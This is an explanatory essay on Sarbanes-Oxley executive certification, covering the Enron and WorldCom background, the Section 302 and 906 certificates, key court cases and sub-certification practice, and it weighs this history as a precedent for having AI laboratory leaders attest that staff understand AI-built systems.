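# Sarbanes-Oxley executive certification as a precedent for attesting that people understand AI-built systems

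## Why executives were made to sign, and why the idea is raised for AI

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on how public companies report their finances, in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecommunications firm WorldCom. The Act requires each company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally sign a statement about every quarterly and annual report and about the internal procedures behind it. This rule covers every company that files such reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. In the final Senate debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), Senator Phil Gramm said the Act covered 16,254 companies.

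AI now writes much of the code at some of the companies that develop it. A proposal modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley certification would have an AI laboratory's leader sign a statement that people on the staff understand what the AI has built. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on what happened after executives had to personally certify their companies' financial reports.

### Executives who said they had not known

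Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, then the largest bankruptcy in US history. According to *Enron* (Beltran, 2002), investigators suspected the company of using partnerships to inflate its profits and hide nearly $1 billion of debt. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran some of those partnerships. Jeffrey Skilling, chief executive for the six months before he left in August 2001, told the U.S. House of Representatives under oath that Enron's financial statements, "as far as I knew," gave an accurate picture of the company. At a Senate hearing later that month, he repeated that he was not an accountant and had relied on Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor. According to Beltran, Senator Jean Carnahan replied that he would then have to explain why he had failed to understand things "any diligent CEO would have understood."

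The witnesses who testified to the House had relied on one another, and each could point to someone else whose job it had been to know what was happening. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee of Enron's board, listed thirteen controls that the board had placed on deals with Fastow's partnerships, including a requirement that Skilling review and approve them. Skilling testified that he had believed adequate controls were in place and that people were complying with them. Andersen had told the audit committee as late as October 2001 that the company's internal controls had no material weaknesses. Jaedicke defended his committee as part-time overseers who depended on what management and the auditors reported to them: "We are not detectives."

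WorldCom followed within months. On 25 June 2002 the company disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion over five quarters, and later estimates put the fraud at $11 billion. Bernard Ebbers, its former chief executive, based his criminal defense on ignorance. His lawyers played jurors a tape from October 2001 in which Ebbers answered an analyst's detailed question with "Those sound like all Scott questions to me" (Los Angeles Times, *Ebbers Pleaded Ignorance on Tapes*, 2005). He meant Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, who had pleaded guilty by the time of the trial. On the stand, Ebbers said "I don't know finance and accounting" and described himself as more of a coach to the company (JURIST, *WorldCom's Ebbers testifies he did not understand accounting, finance*, 2005).

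The jury convicted him anyway, in March 2005. The SEC's *Bernard J. Ebbers* (2005) also alleges that he signed multiple filings containing false information, which he neither admitted nor denied when he settled. So chief executives were already signing company reports before 2002, and a plea of ignorance could already fail. This complicates the usual story that the certificate closed a legal gap that had let guilty executives escape.

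The new signature could plausibly change how an officer behaved before a fraud came out. Ebbers was convicted almost three years after the company's disclosure, and his conviction did nothing for the people who had bought the shares. An officer who has to vouch personally for a report every quarter has a reason to ask questions while the report can still be changed. According to the text reproduced in Deloitte's *President Bush's "Ten-Point Plan"*, President George W. Bush's plan of March 2002 put the duty on the chief executive because officers work full-time for the company, and shareholders and directors do not. That reason fits the Enron testimony rather well, since Jaedicke stressed that his committee's role was part-time.

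Under the President's version, however, an officer who had deliberately avoided learning anything could have signed truthfully. The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002) quotes it as having the chief executive attest to fair disclosure of "the information of which the CEO is aware." Skilling and Ebbers both claimed to have been unaware.

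The Act as passed partly closed this gap. The Senate Banking Committee gave as a reason for the certificate that observers blamed the recent failures on defects in companies' procedures for monitoring results and controls. Section 302 keeps a knowledge qualifier, "based on the officer's knowledge," but it also makes the signer accept responsibility for the procedures meant to bring important information up to them. An officer who signs and then turns out to have heard nothing still has to explain why the procedures didn't inform them.

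Reform had lost momentum in the spring of 2002, and the WorldCom disclosure revived it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*. The Senate banking committee had approved its bill by 17 votes to 4 a week before the disclosure. The full Senate voted 97 to 0 three weeks after the disclosure, and Bush signed the Act on 30 July, two weeks later.

### The order of 27 June 2002

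The SEC moved even faster, using its investigative powers two days after WorldCom's announcement to order the chief executives and chief financial officers of the country's largest public companies to swear to reports they had already filed. It published a list of 945 companies, all with annual revenue above $1.2 billion (SEC, 2002), and a month later it gave the count as 947 (SEC, 2002). The deadline for most of them was 14 August.

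Under the SEC's order, each officer had to either sign a set form or file a sworn statement describing the facts that would make the form incorrect. Either way, the officer had to say whether the board's audit committee had reviewed the statement, and the SEC posted all the statements on its website. The SEC estimated in the order that each response would take about 25 hours on average.

Harvey Pitt, then the SEC's chairman, presented the order as requiring executives to swear that their numbers were correct and that "they've left nothing important out." The form they had to sign, the SEC's *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002), was milder and began "To the best of my knowledge, based upon a review of the covered reports." An officer who had read the reports carefully could sign it in good faith even if the reports were wrong.

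A week before the deadline, officers at only 87 of the 704 companies then due had filed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. Nearly all of the rest filed on time. Of the 691 companies in the final count for 14 August, the SEC (2002) found 16 whose officers did not certify and instead filed explanations or wording that differed from the required text. One company, in bankruptcy liquidation, neither filed nor obtained an extension. *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* (Bai, Hu and Hsiao, 2022) covers the statements of 833 companies, including those with later deadlines. Officers signed the exact form at 816 of them and explained why they could not at 5. The filings of the other 12 had some other defect, such as a missing signature.

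Pitt announced that the procedure had achieved its aims, but that is hard to tell from the count alone. A signature rate of 98 percent could mean that nearly every large American company had accurate books, or that the form was easy to sign. The SEC's staff sorted the statements by whether they matched the set wording, which didn't test the accounts themselves. The second option may have been more informative, because it gave officers a lawful way to decline to sign and explain why, and a few of them did so in public.

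Congress made executive certification permanent, and extended it from fewer than a thousand companies to many thousands, before anyone had seen how the largest companies would respond to the order. Bush signed the Act two weeks before the order's August deadline.

### Controls, weaknesses and restatements

The certificates use a few accounting terms, and one example covers most of them. Suppose a company makes industrial pumps. On 30 December a sales manager enters a $3 million sale for pumps that will leave the warehouse and pass to the customer in January, so the revenue belongs to the next year. If a second person compares each large sale with the shipping records before the books close, she will see the mismatch and correct the entry.

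Her check is part of the company's *internal control over financial reporting*, the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. The assurance can't be absolute, because her check fails if she is careless or colludes with the sales manager.

Without the second person, the company has a gap in its controls. Accountants call the gap a *material weakness* if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error would go undetected, so a company can have one even in a year when every entry happens to be right. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. A misplaced $3 million sale could easily be material for a pump maker with a yearly profit of $10 million. For one with a profit of $10 billion, it would be too small to matter, though many such entries together might be material.

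If the error gets through and someone finds it after publication, the company has to correct accounts that investors have already used, which is called a *restatement*. A restatement records an error that happened, so it differs from a material weakness, which is a judgment about errors that could happen, although the two often occur together.

*Disclosure controls* cover more than the books. Suppose the pump maker's largest customer tells a regional manager that it will leave next spring. Every entry in the books is still correct, but the company may well have to tell its investors. Disclosure controls are the procedures that get such news from the regional office to the senior officers before the next report goes out.

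A second clerk can stop a sales manager but is much less likely to stop the people who run the company, a limit that is relevant to both scandals. According to the SEC's complaint, senior WorldCom officers, including Ebbers, caused false entries, often in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Internal controls work mostly on people below the top, which is one reason for giving a personal duty to the officers who could order everyone else to ignore those controls.

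Three sections of the Act turn these concepts into obligations:

- Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report, covering the report and the controls behind it.
- Section 404 requires management to publish a yearly assessment of internal control over financial reporting, and its subsection (b) requires larger companies to have the outside auditor give a separate opinion on those controls (the auditor attestation).
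- Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate from the same two officers, with criminal penalties for a false one.

FaegreBD's *CEOs and CFOs Required to Certify SEC Reports* (2002), a law firm's note to clients written ten days after the Act, says that Section 906 took effect at once, while Section 302 had to wait for the SEC to write rules. It also reports the SEC's view that certification under the agency's own earlier draft would merely reinforce a responsibility senior officers already had.

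### From company accounts to AI-built systems

This history is relevant now because AI systems are doing more of the work at AI laboratories. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads," with people supervising, had risen from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days' length under human direction.

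These figures are all self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led, and OpenAI relied on its own measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) noted that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. The figures also don't show whether engineers understand the AI-written changes, which matters most here. A laboratory whose engineers study every change and one whose engineers approve changes unread could both truthfully report 80 percent.

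An *AI-built system* is software, a model or a research process for which AI produced most of the design or code. The worry is that such systems accumulate *comprehension gaps*, parts that no responsible person can explain, predict or safely change to a stated standard. Under the proposal, a laboratory's leader would sign an *attestation of understanding*, a statement that named staff understand specified AI-built systems.

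As in 2002, a leader answers for work that he or she did not do and could not check alone, and the head of an AI laboratory could say the equivalent of "I don't know finance and accounting." Still, applying the precedent to AI is an inference, and one difference between the cases could defeat it. At WorldCom, Sullivan knew about the fraud, and a certificate had to get that knowledge to the person signing. With an AI-built system, nobody may have the knowledge the signer needs. Requiring a signature might still give the laboratory a reason to create it, by assigning engineers to study the system or by slowing down until they have. The financial record can't settle whether it would, because companies in 2002 did not face quite that problem.

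A leader might attest to three different things. The first is that a result is correct, for example that the pump maker's revenue was $400 million, or that a piece of AI-written code removes private data from a training set. An outsider can check this by recounting or testing. The second is that staff followed a process, for example that a second person compared every large sale with the shipping records, or that two engineers reviewed every change to the code. An outsider would check this by looking at the records. The third is that people understand the accounts or the code. At the pump maker, this would mean that someone can explain why the company counts a sale when it does and what would change if customers could return the pumps. At the laboratory, it would mean that a named engineer can explain how the code recognizes private data, predict what it will do with a kind of document it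 has not processed before, and change it without breaking something else. Records and tests help less with this claim, so somebody would have to examine the engineer.

Any of these can be true when the others are not. Code can pass every test even though nobody knows how it works, and two engineers can approve a change that neither understood. An engineer can also understand a system well and know that it is broken.

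According to FaegreBD's list of its required contents, a Section 302 certificate has the officer vouch for the report and the controls. No item on the list concerns whether the officer or anyone else in the company understands its accounts. The two decades of evidence on these certificates therefore bear fairly directly on what happens when executives vouch for numbers and procedures, but offer only a looser analogy for a signed claim about what people understand.

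## What the certificate says and what a false one costs

Congress decided what the Section 302 certificate had to cover, and the SEC wrote the form. The form appears in Item 601(b)(31) of Regulation S-K, which governs the contents of company reports (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). It is about a page long and has five numbered paragraphs. The chief executive and the chief financial officer sign separate copies. A typical US company files three quarterly reports and one annual report, so its two officers sign eight certificates a year.

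| Paragraph | What the officer certifies | Limited by "Based on my knowledge"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer has reviewed the report. | No |
| 2 | The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading. | Yes |
| 3 | The financial information fairly presents the company's condition, results and cash flows. | Yes |
| 4 | The two officers are responsible for the company's controls, have designed them or supervised their design, and have evaluated the disclosure controls. | No |
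| 5 | The two officers have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious control deficiencies and about fraud by people involved in the controls. | No |

### What each paragraph commits the officer to

An officer only has to have read the report to sign paragraph 1 truthfully. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), which adopted the first version of the form, described the work behind a certificate as "reading and thinking critically" about each report. The SEC estimated that this would add five hours per company to the preparation of a foreign company's annual report, which is little time for two people to think critically about a multinational's accounts. Its one-time order of June 2002 had assumed about 25 hours per response, though each response covered several past reports.

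Paragraph 2 covers omissions as well as false statements. Suppose the pump maker's largest customer has given notice that it will leave in the spring, and the annual report says that this customer has bought from the company for twenty years. That statement is true, but the report could still mislead investors because it omits the notice.

Paragraph 3 covers the financial information as a whole. The SEC deliberately did not tie "fairly present" to generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules for company accounts. In the SEC's view, a fair presentation also requires management to choose suitable accounting policies and add whatever investors need for a materially accurate and complete picture. An officer therefore can't defend a misleading report just by showing that each entry followed those rules.

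Paragraphs 2 and 3 both begin "Based on my knowledge," a qualifier the SEC took from the statute, the U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*. The SEC commented only that the qualifier was not meant to change corporate officers' existing obligations. This clarifies little, because people disagreed after Enron about how much a chief executive was obliged to find out.

Paragraph 4, the longest, has no such qualifier. The officers accept responsibility for disclosure controls and internal control over financial reporting, and state that they designed these controls or supervised their design. The disclosure controls must ensure that material information is "made known to us by others within those entities," meaning the company and its subsidiaries. The officers also certify that they evaluated the disclosure controls as of the end of the period, that the report contains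 their conclusions, and that it discloses any change in the latest quarter that materially affected internal control over financial reporting.

In the original 2002 form, officers certified that they had designed the disclosure controls, but made no such statement about internal control over financial reporting. The SEC revised the form in 2003, and the current text covers the design of both. The quarterly evaluation in paragraph 4 still covers only the disclosure controls, while the full assessment of internal control over financial reporting happens once a year, in the Section 404 report.

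In paragraph 4, the officers certify only that they have evaluated the disclosure controls and published a conclusion, not that the controls work. The conclusion may be that the controls are ineffective, so an officer at a badly run company can sign a truthful certificate. However, companies that admit weaknesses tend to be penalized more, which gives the officer a reason to prefer a favorable conclusion.

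In paragraph 5, the officers certify that they have privately disclosed all material weaknesses and *significant deficiencies* to the outside auditors and the board's audit committee. Significant deficiencies are control problems less severe than a material weakness but serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the accounts. An officer who signs after withholding such information from a committee like Enron's makes a false certification.

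The officers must also have disclosed any fraud, "whether or not material," by managers or by other employees with a significant role in internal control over financial reporting. If the pump maker's controller, who approves every accounting entry, padded his expenses by $900, the officers would have to report it. The amount is too small to matter to investors, but the auditors would want to know that the person approving the entries had cheated.

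Paragraph 5 limits the certification in a different way from the knowledge qualifier. The officers disclose deficiencies "based on our most recent evaluation" of internal control over financial reporting. A superficial evaluation will probably find few deficiencies, leaving the officers little to disclose.

### Why officers may not change the wording

The 2002 release barred any change to the certificate's text, even one that "would appear to be inconsequential in nature." The current rule in the eCFR, *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, still requires the specified form.

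A fixed text lets anyone quickly see whether an officer has signed the full statement, even with thousands of companies filing every quarter, and avoids the sorting that the June 2002 order required. It also stops a company's lawyers from weakening the statement a few words at a time.

The fixed text also has a drawback, because the permanent certificate doesn't let an executive give a sworn explanation instead, as the June 2002 order did. Suppose a finance chief doubts the figures from one foreign subsidiary. She can't write her doubts into the certificate. She can have the figures corrected, have the problem disclosed in the report itself, or refuse to sign, which leaves the report without a required certificate. Without the option to explain, she is under more pressure to resolve the doubt before the filing date, but also to sign despite it.

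When a company amends a report, the SEC's staff lets officers leave some paragraphs out of the certification. According to the staff's answer, as reproduced by the accounting firm PwC, officers may omit paragraph 3 if the amendment contains no financial information, and paragraphs 4 and 5 if it neither contains nor needs to contain anything about the controls.

Issuers of asset-backed securities, which pool loans and pass the borrowers' payments on to investors, have a separate certificate. Its signer must name any unaffiliated companies on whose information he or she has "reasonably relied," such as the firm that collects the loan payments. This is because, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations, the signer sometimes has to rely on parties outside his or her control. The ordinary certificate has no line for naming the people the signer relied on, even though the head of a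 large company depends on others for nearly everything in the report.

### No paragraph concerns understanding

None of the five paragraphs requires the officer to claim to understand the business or the computer systems that produce its accounts. Paragraph 1 comes closest, since the officer states that they have reviewed the report, but people can review a document without understanding it. A chief executive might read the note on how the company records revenue from long-term contracts, not understand it, and ask the finance chief whether it is right. If the finance chief says yes and the controls are in order, the chief executive can probably sign all five paragraphs in good faith.

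Another certificate in the same regulation comes closer. The SEC added Item 601(b)(36) in 2014 for certain public offerings of asset-backed securities. The chief executive of the company that assembles the pool of loans certifies that he or she has reviewed the prospectus and is "familiar with, in all material respects," the loans, the structure of the deal and the main contracts. This statement is not limited to what the signer knows. In a later paragraph, which is limited that way, the signer certifies that there is a reasonable basis for concluding that the structure will produce the expected payments, and states that the certificate does not guarantee them.

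This is a useful but limited precedent for an attestation of understanding. In at least one area, regulators have required an executive to vouch for personal familiarity with a complicated product. But "familiar with" is a low standard, and the rule sets no test of it. It may not require the signer to be able to explain what happens to each class of investor if a tenth of the borrowers default. The certificate also covers one deal on one date, as the prospectus describes it. An AI laboratory's leader would be attesting to other people's understanding of a system that may change every day, perhaps with no equivalent of a prospectus to compare it with. The wording of the securities certificate doesn't show whether it has made executives more knowledgeable.

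### The criminal certificate

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires the same two officers to certify in the Section 906 certificate that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US law on public companies' disclosures. They must also certify that the report's information fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results of operations. The certificate contains no separate statement about controls.

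The two certificates treat knowledge differently. In the Section 302 certificate, the words "based on my knowledge" limit what the officer is claiming. Section 906 puts no qualifier in the claim, and the officer's knowledge matters for the punishment instead. The maximum penalties are:

- a fine of $1 million, ten years in prison, or both, for an officer who certifies "knowing" that the report does not meet the requirements;
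- a fine of $5 million, twenty years in prison, or both, for an officer who "willfully" certifies, knowing the same thing.

Both offenses therefore require actual knowledge that something is wrong with the report, so a chief executive who carelessly signs a very inaccurate one commits neither.

The statute does not define "willfully," which has several meanings in US criminal law, but courts often take it to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Suppose the pump maker's finance chief knows that the annual revenue includes a $3 million sale that belongs to January, and signs anyway. That would meet the "knowing" standard if the sale is large enough to make the report noncompliant. To prove that she acted willfully under this reading, a prosecutor would also have to show that she knew signing was illegal. In practice the two standards will often overlap, because a finance chief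 who has signed such a certificate every quarter can't easily claim that she thought a false one was legal.

This provision's heading in the criminal code refers to a "failure" to certify, but its penalties apply only to people who sign. An officer who refuses to sign violates the requirement but doesn't commit the crime the provision defines. That seems sensible, since the threat of prison for refusing would push officers who have doubts toward signing.

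The Section 906 certificate carries heavier criminal penalties than the Section 302 certificate but is weaker in some other respects. The Code of Federal Regulations prescribes no wording for it, so each company drafts its own, and some add "to my knowledge." Companies also have to file the Section 302 certificate, but they only "furnish" the Section 906 one. That leaves investors one less route to compensation, because Section 18 of the 1934 Act, which lets them sue over false statements they relied on, covers only filed documents.

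Criminal charges for false certification have been uncommon. One likely reason is that securities fraud, which is covered in the same chapter of the criminal code, carries up to 25 years in prison. A prosecutor who can prove that an officer knew the accounts were false will often have the evidence to charge fraud as well, and a certification charge then adds little to the possible sentence. A certification charge is simpler, though, because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove a scheme to defraud. It may be most useful against an officer who learned of the fraud late and signed anyway.

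### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

The first chief executive to stand trial for false certification was Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud that had inflated the company's earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former HealthSouth finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had carried out the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham acquitted him on all 36 counts, including those for false certification.

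The verdict is weaker evidence that the certificate failed than people sometimes claim. The jurors also acquitted Scrushy of conspiracy and fraud, charges that did not depend on the Act. If they doubted that he knew about the fraud, they had to acquit him of certifying the accounts "knowing" that they were wrong. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted Ebbers, who similarly claimed ignorance, in a case about events that mostly predated the Act. Whether the jurors believed the witnesses seems to have mattered more than whether the defendant had signed a certificate.

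The case shows that Section 906 did not make knowledge easier to prove. Scrushy's signature established that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew when he signed. The certificate was more useful against Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, who admitted knowing the accounts were false and had pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges including false certification.

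Civil courts require less proof than criminal ones. In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' lawsuit found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

### SEC v. Jensen

The clearest ruling on a signer's duties, and the source for the facts below, is *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It came from the SEC's civil case against two officers of Basin Water, a small Californian company. Peter Jensen founded the company in 1999 to make water-treatment units for towns and cities. He hired Thomas Tekulve as finance chief in 2004, and the company went public in May 2006. The SEC alleged that the two men overstated Basin's revenue from its first quarter as a public company until the end of 2007. After they left in 2008, Basin restated its accounts for 2006 and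 2007.

According to the SEC, Basin recorded revenue from conditional or incomplete sales. It also lent money to specially created companies, which used it to buy Basin's equipment and had no reasonable prospect of repaying the loans. The officers replied that they had expected those buyers to obtain outside financing.

One disputed sale shows how hard it can be to establish what a signer knew. In September 2006 a representative of the firm Thermax offered to buy two units, on condition that Thermax first received an order from Venezuela's state oil company. The representative testified that Jensen accepted the condition by telephone, but Jensen testified that he rejected it. The purchase order that followed, for $860,320, did not spell out the condition but did include a line about adopting the terms of the Venezuelan order. Basin recorded $642,000 of revenue from the sale over the next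 four quarters. If the condition still applied, Basin had counted money it might never collect, and much of the evidence about whether Jensen knew this was the two men's conflicting testimony about a phone call.

The SEC sued in 2011. Before trial, District Judge Manuel Real dismissed the false certification claim, ruling that an officer could break the certification rule by failing to sign but not by signing something false. After a trial without a jury, he found for both officers on all the remaining claims, as the SEC's *Court Finds Defendants Not Liable in Financial Fraud Case* (2014) acknowledged.

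The Ninth Circuit overturned the result in 2016. It sent most of the case back because the SEC had been entitled to a jury, and it rejected Judge Real's reading of the certification rule. The officers had argued that bans on fraud already covered false statements, so the rule needed only to ensure that officers signed. The judges answered that a duty to file a document with the SEC includes a duty to file a truthful one, as courts had held for other reports required under the same part of the 1934 Act.

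The court also relied on the ordinary meaning of "certify," reasoning that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant." It concluded that officers may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate." This standard requires more than not knowing of an error, and it suggests that an officer who has looked at nothing has no basis for the certificate. The court did not say how much an officer must do to have a sufficient basis, and its rulings bind only the federal courts in its region.

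The court did not decide whether Jensen and Tekulve's certificates were false. The case ended in 2017, about a decade after the disputed accounts. The final judgment in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al* (Central District of California, 2017) required Jensen to pay a civil penalty of $130,000 and reimburse $1,551,077 to the trust handling Basin's liquidation. Tekulve agreed to a separate judgment from the same court that permanently barred him from violating the main securities-fraud provisions.

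### Losing pay without personal misconduct

Jensen had to reimburse almost twelve times the amount of his penalty. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires this kind of reimbursement when a company has to restate its accounts because misconduct led it to break the financial reporting rules. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then return any bonuses, other incentive pay and pay in shares they received in the twelve months after the company first published the faulty accounts, along with any profit they made from selling the company's stock during that time.

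The Ninth Circuit held that misconduct by the company is enough to trigger Section 304, rejecting Judge Real's reading that the officers themselves must be guilty of it. The court read "as a result of misconduct" as describing the company's failure to comply, not the officers' conduct. It also noted that an earlier version of the House bill would have taken pay only from an officer or director who had engaged in misconduct, and that Congress passed broader language. Most lower courts had agreed, the court said, including one in Arizona that reasoned that a chief executive can benefit unfairly from misconduct without being aware of it.

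Suppose the pump maker's sales manager forges shipping records without the chief executive's knowledge. In the year after the accounts come out, the chief executive receives a $500,000 bonus and makes $300,000 from selling shares. When the company discovers the forgery and restates its accounts, he owes it $800,000, even if he committed no crime and signed the certificate honestly. If the error had been an innocent mistake, he would owe nothing under Section 304.

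This makes ignorance much less attractive financially, because the officer loses the money either way. But the rule applies only after a restatement, and the two people who could lose their pay have a lot of influence over whether the company issues one, so in principle the rule could discourage some companies from correcting their accounts. A newer rule has partly overtaken Section 304. Since late 2023 the stock exchanges, on the SEC's instructions, have required listed companies to recover excess incentive pay from executives after a restatement, even if there was no misconduct.

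A similar rule for AI laboratories would remove the need to prove what a leader knew about AI-written code, which could be even harder than reconstructing a phone call. But Section 304 is triggered by a restatement, a dated public event that shows the earlier figures were wrong. No obvious equivalent would show that nobody understands a system. A laboratory might use a failed examination of its engineers or a serious accident as the trigger, though an accident can also happen with a system that people understand well. This argument is an inference from how Section 304 works, and no court or regulator has tested it on AI.

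### Does the knowledge qualifier reward ignorance?

Read literally, paragraphs 2 and 3 of the Section 302 certificate are easier to sign the less an officer knows. Suppose two finance chiefs have reports containing the same $3 million error. One visits the warehouse, hears that the sales manager has been recording sales early, and now has to investigate before she can sign. The other stays in his office, hears nothing, and can say without any effort that the report is correct "based on my knowledge."

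The usual reply is that paragraph 4 removes this defense. *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a law firm's memo, points out that officers must evaluate the disclosure controls and publish their conclusions, which makes it hard for them to claim they didn't know what the company disclosed. If the warehouse staff knew about the early sales and the finance chief didn't, he has to explain why his evaluation of the controls missed the failure.

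Two other rules support this reply. The Ninth Circuit requires a sufficient basis for certifying, so ignorance alone is not enough. Criminal courts generally treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. An officer who tells his staff not to put bad news in writing could therefore lose the defense that he didn't know.

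## How a signer relies on other people's knowledge

Even an officer who wants to know everything can personally check only a little of it. The pump maker might record 40,000 sales a year at six sites, and its chief executive may have only a few days to review the annual report. The certificate's fourth paragraph allows for this, on the assumption that other people in the company will bring material information to the officers.

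The law leaves companies to decide how that information travels. In its 2002 release, the SEC declined to require any particular procedures for the officers' review and expected each company to develop a process that suited its business. Many companies have settled on a similar sequence, which is part law and part custom. For the pump maker's annual report it might run like this:

| Step | Law or custom? |
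|---|---|
| Staff document and test the controls over the accounts | Law, once a year, by a method the company chooses |
| Managers sign sub-certifications for their own areas | Custom |
| A disclosure committee collects the exceptions, meaning anything a manager could not confirm | Custom, on the SEC's recommendation |
| The two officers evaluate the disclosure controls | Law, every quarter |
| The officers question managers about the draft report | Custom |
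| The officers sign | Law, and nobody may sign for them |

### Testing a control

The sequence starts with the *control owner*, the employee responsible for a particular check. At the pump maker, this is the clerk who compares each large sale with the shipping records. She saves a copy of each comparison, and a tester, often from the internal audit department, later examines the copies.

The SEC's rules for the yearly assessment, published in the Federal Register (2003), require management to judge its controls against a recognized framework whose authors consulted the public. The SEC accepted one called *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* without making it compulsory, and most US companies use it. People call it COSO, after the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, the group of five accounting and finance associations that published it in 1992 and revised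 it in 2013. It divides internal control into five components:

- The *control environment* is the attitude of the people in charge. If the sales manager can bully the clerk without consequences, her check is worth little.
- *Risk assessment* means working out where the accounts could go wrong, for example in sales recorded in the last week of December.
- *Control activities* are the checks themselves, such as the clerk's comparison.
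- *Information and communication* covers whether the shipping records reach the clerk in time and whether her findings reach someone who can act on them.
- *Monitoring* means checking that the other four still work.

All five must be present and working together. The SEC noted in its 2007 guidance to management that the overall verdict under the framework is a subjective judgment.

Under that guidance, managers first ask "what could go wrong" in each part of the accounts, then look for an existing control that would prevent or catch the error, and then gather evidence that the control operates. They don't have to examine every control. If two controls cover the same risk, they may pick the one easier to test.

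A control can fail in its design or in its operation. If the clerk compares sales with a list that the sales manager wrote, the design is bad, and she could do her job perfectly without catching anything. If she uses the real shipping records, the design is fine, but the operation still fails if she is on leave in the last week of December and nobody covers for her. Under the guidance, managers also consider whether the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do it well.

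Testers commonly begin by tracing one transaction from start to finish, which accountants call a walkthrough. A tester might follow a single $400,000 order through the credit approval, the warehouse's shipping record, the invoice, the clerk's comparison and the entry in the accounts. At each step the tester looks at the document and asks the employee what they do with it and what they would do if it were missing or wrong. This is probably the closest the process comes to examining whether people understand their part of the system, since it can reveal that an employee knows only to click "approve", which a signed form would not show.

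One order is weak evidence about the rest of the year, so the tester would also take a sample, perhaps 25 large sales, and look for evidence of the comparison in each. Asking the clerk whether she always makes the comparison would not be enough. According to the Federal Register, inquiry alone generally does not give management an adequate basis for its assessment, and the company has to keep documents that support its conclusion. Management can delegate the testing to staff it supervises, but it can't delegate its assessment to the outside auditor, who tests the controls separately at larger companies.

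Suppose the pump maker replaces the clerk with a program that blocks any invoice without a matching shipping record. Under the 2007 guidance, managers may find this automated control more efficient to evaluate than a manual one, if the company's general computer controls work, including those over program changes. A program that worked in March will work the same way in November if nobody has altered it. This suggests that the advantage would shrink at an AI laboratory where AI rewrites much of the code every week, because each change could make the earlier test outdated.

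### What managers sign

Employees report the results upward in sub-certifications. In a typical one, a division head states that her unit followed its controls and that she knows of nothing else the company should disclose. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a legal guide to the certificates, notes that the Act does not require these statements, although a large company may find it hard to manage without them. Some companies collect them in sequence. In an example from *Creating certification programs*, part of the help pages for the compliance software HighBond, three people answer one after another, starting with the person closest to the business operations.

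Nearly all companies that have answered surveys about sub-certification use it. The accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body for corporate secretaries and company lawyers, surveyed 102 companies in late 2025. According to EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026), 92 percent collected sub-certifications every quarter. Most had more than ten signers, and a quarter had more than fifty.

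The signers tend to be senior. Among the respondents, 71 percent named top executives other than the two certifying officers as signers and 66 percent named senior vice presidents, but only half named control owners and 9 percent named staff at manager level. So at many companies the clerk who compares the sales with the shipping records signs nothing, and her knowledge enters the process only if she has told someone who signs.

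The questions are mostly general. In the survey, 85 percent of companies asked signers to acknowledge that they had complied with the internal controls in their area. Only 49 percent asked specifically about undisclosed problems with customers, suppliers or other business partners. If the pump maker were among the rest, no specific question would prompt its regional manager to mention that the largest customer is leaving. Just 3 percent of companies asked whether the signer had used AI to produce the information.

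FindLaw advises companies to tailor each form to what its signer personally knows, and suggests that specific facts can be more useful than general conclusions. But companies may be moving toward using one form for every signer. Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, reported that about 48 percent of roughly 100 companies in an earlier Society survey used a single version of the form. In 2025 it was 68 percent. The two groups of companies may not be comparable, and the questions may have differed, so the actual change could be smaller. Still, a form that suits both the head of tax and the head of human resources probably can't include many questions about either person's own work.

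### Whether the signatures bring up problems

Evidence on whether sub-certification brings concerns to light is limited. EY found that many companies had rarely or never identified a concern through it. One respondent said that formal concerns were rare but that the process could prompt conversations or edits to the draft report.

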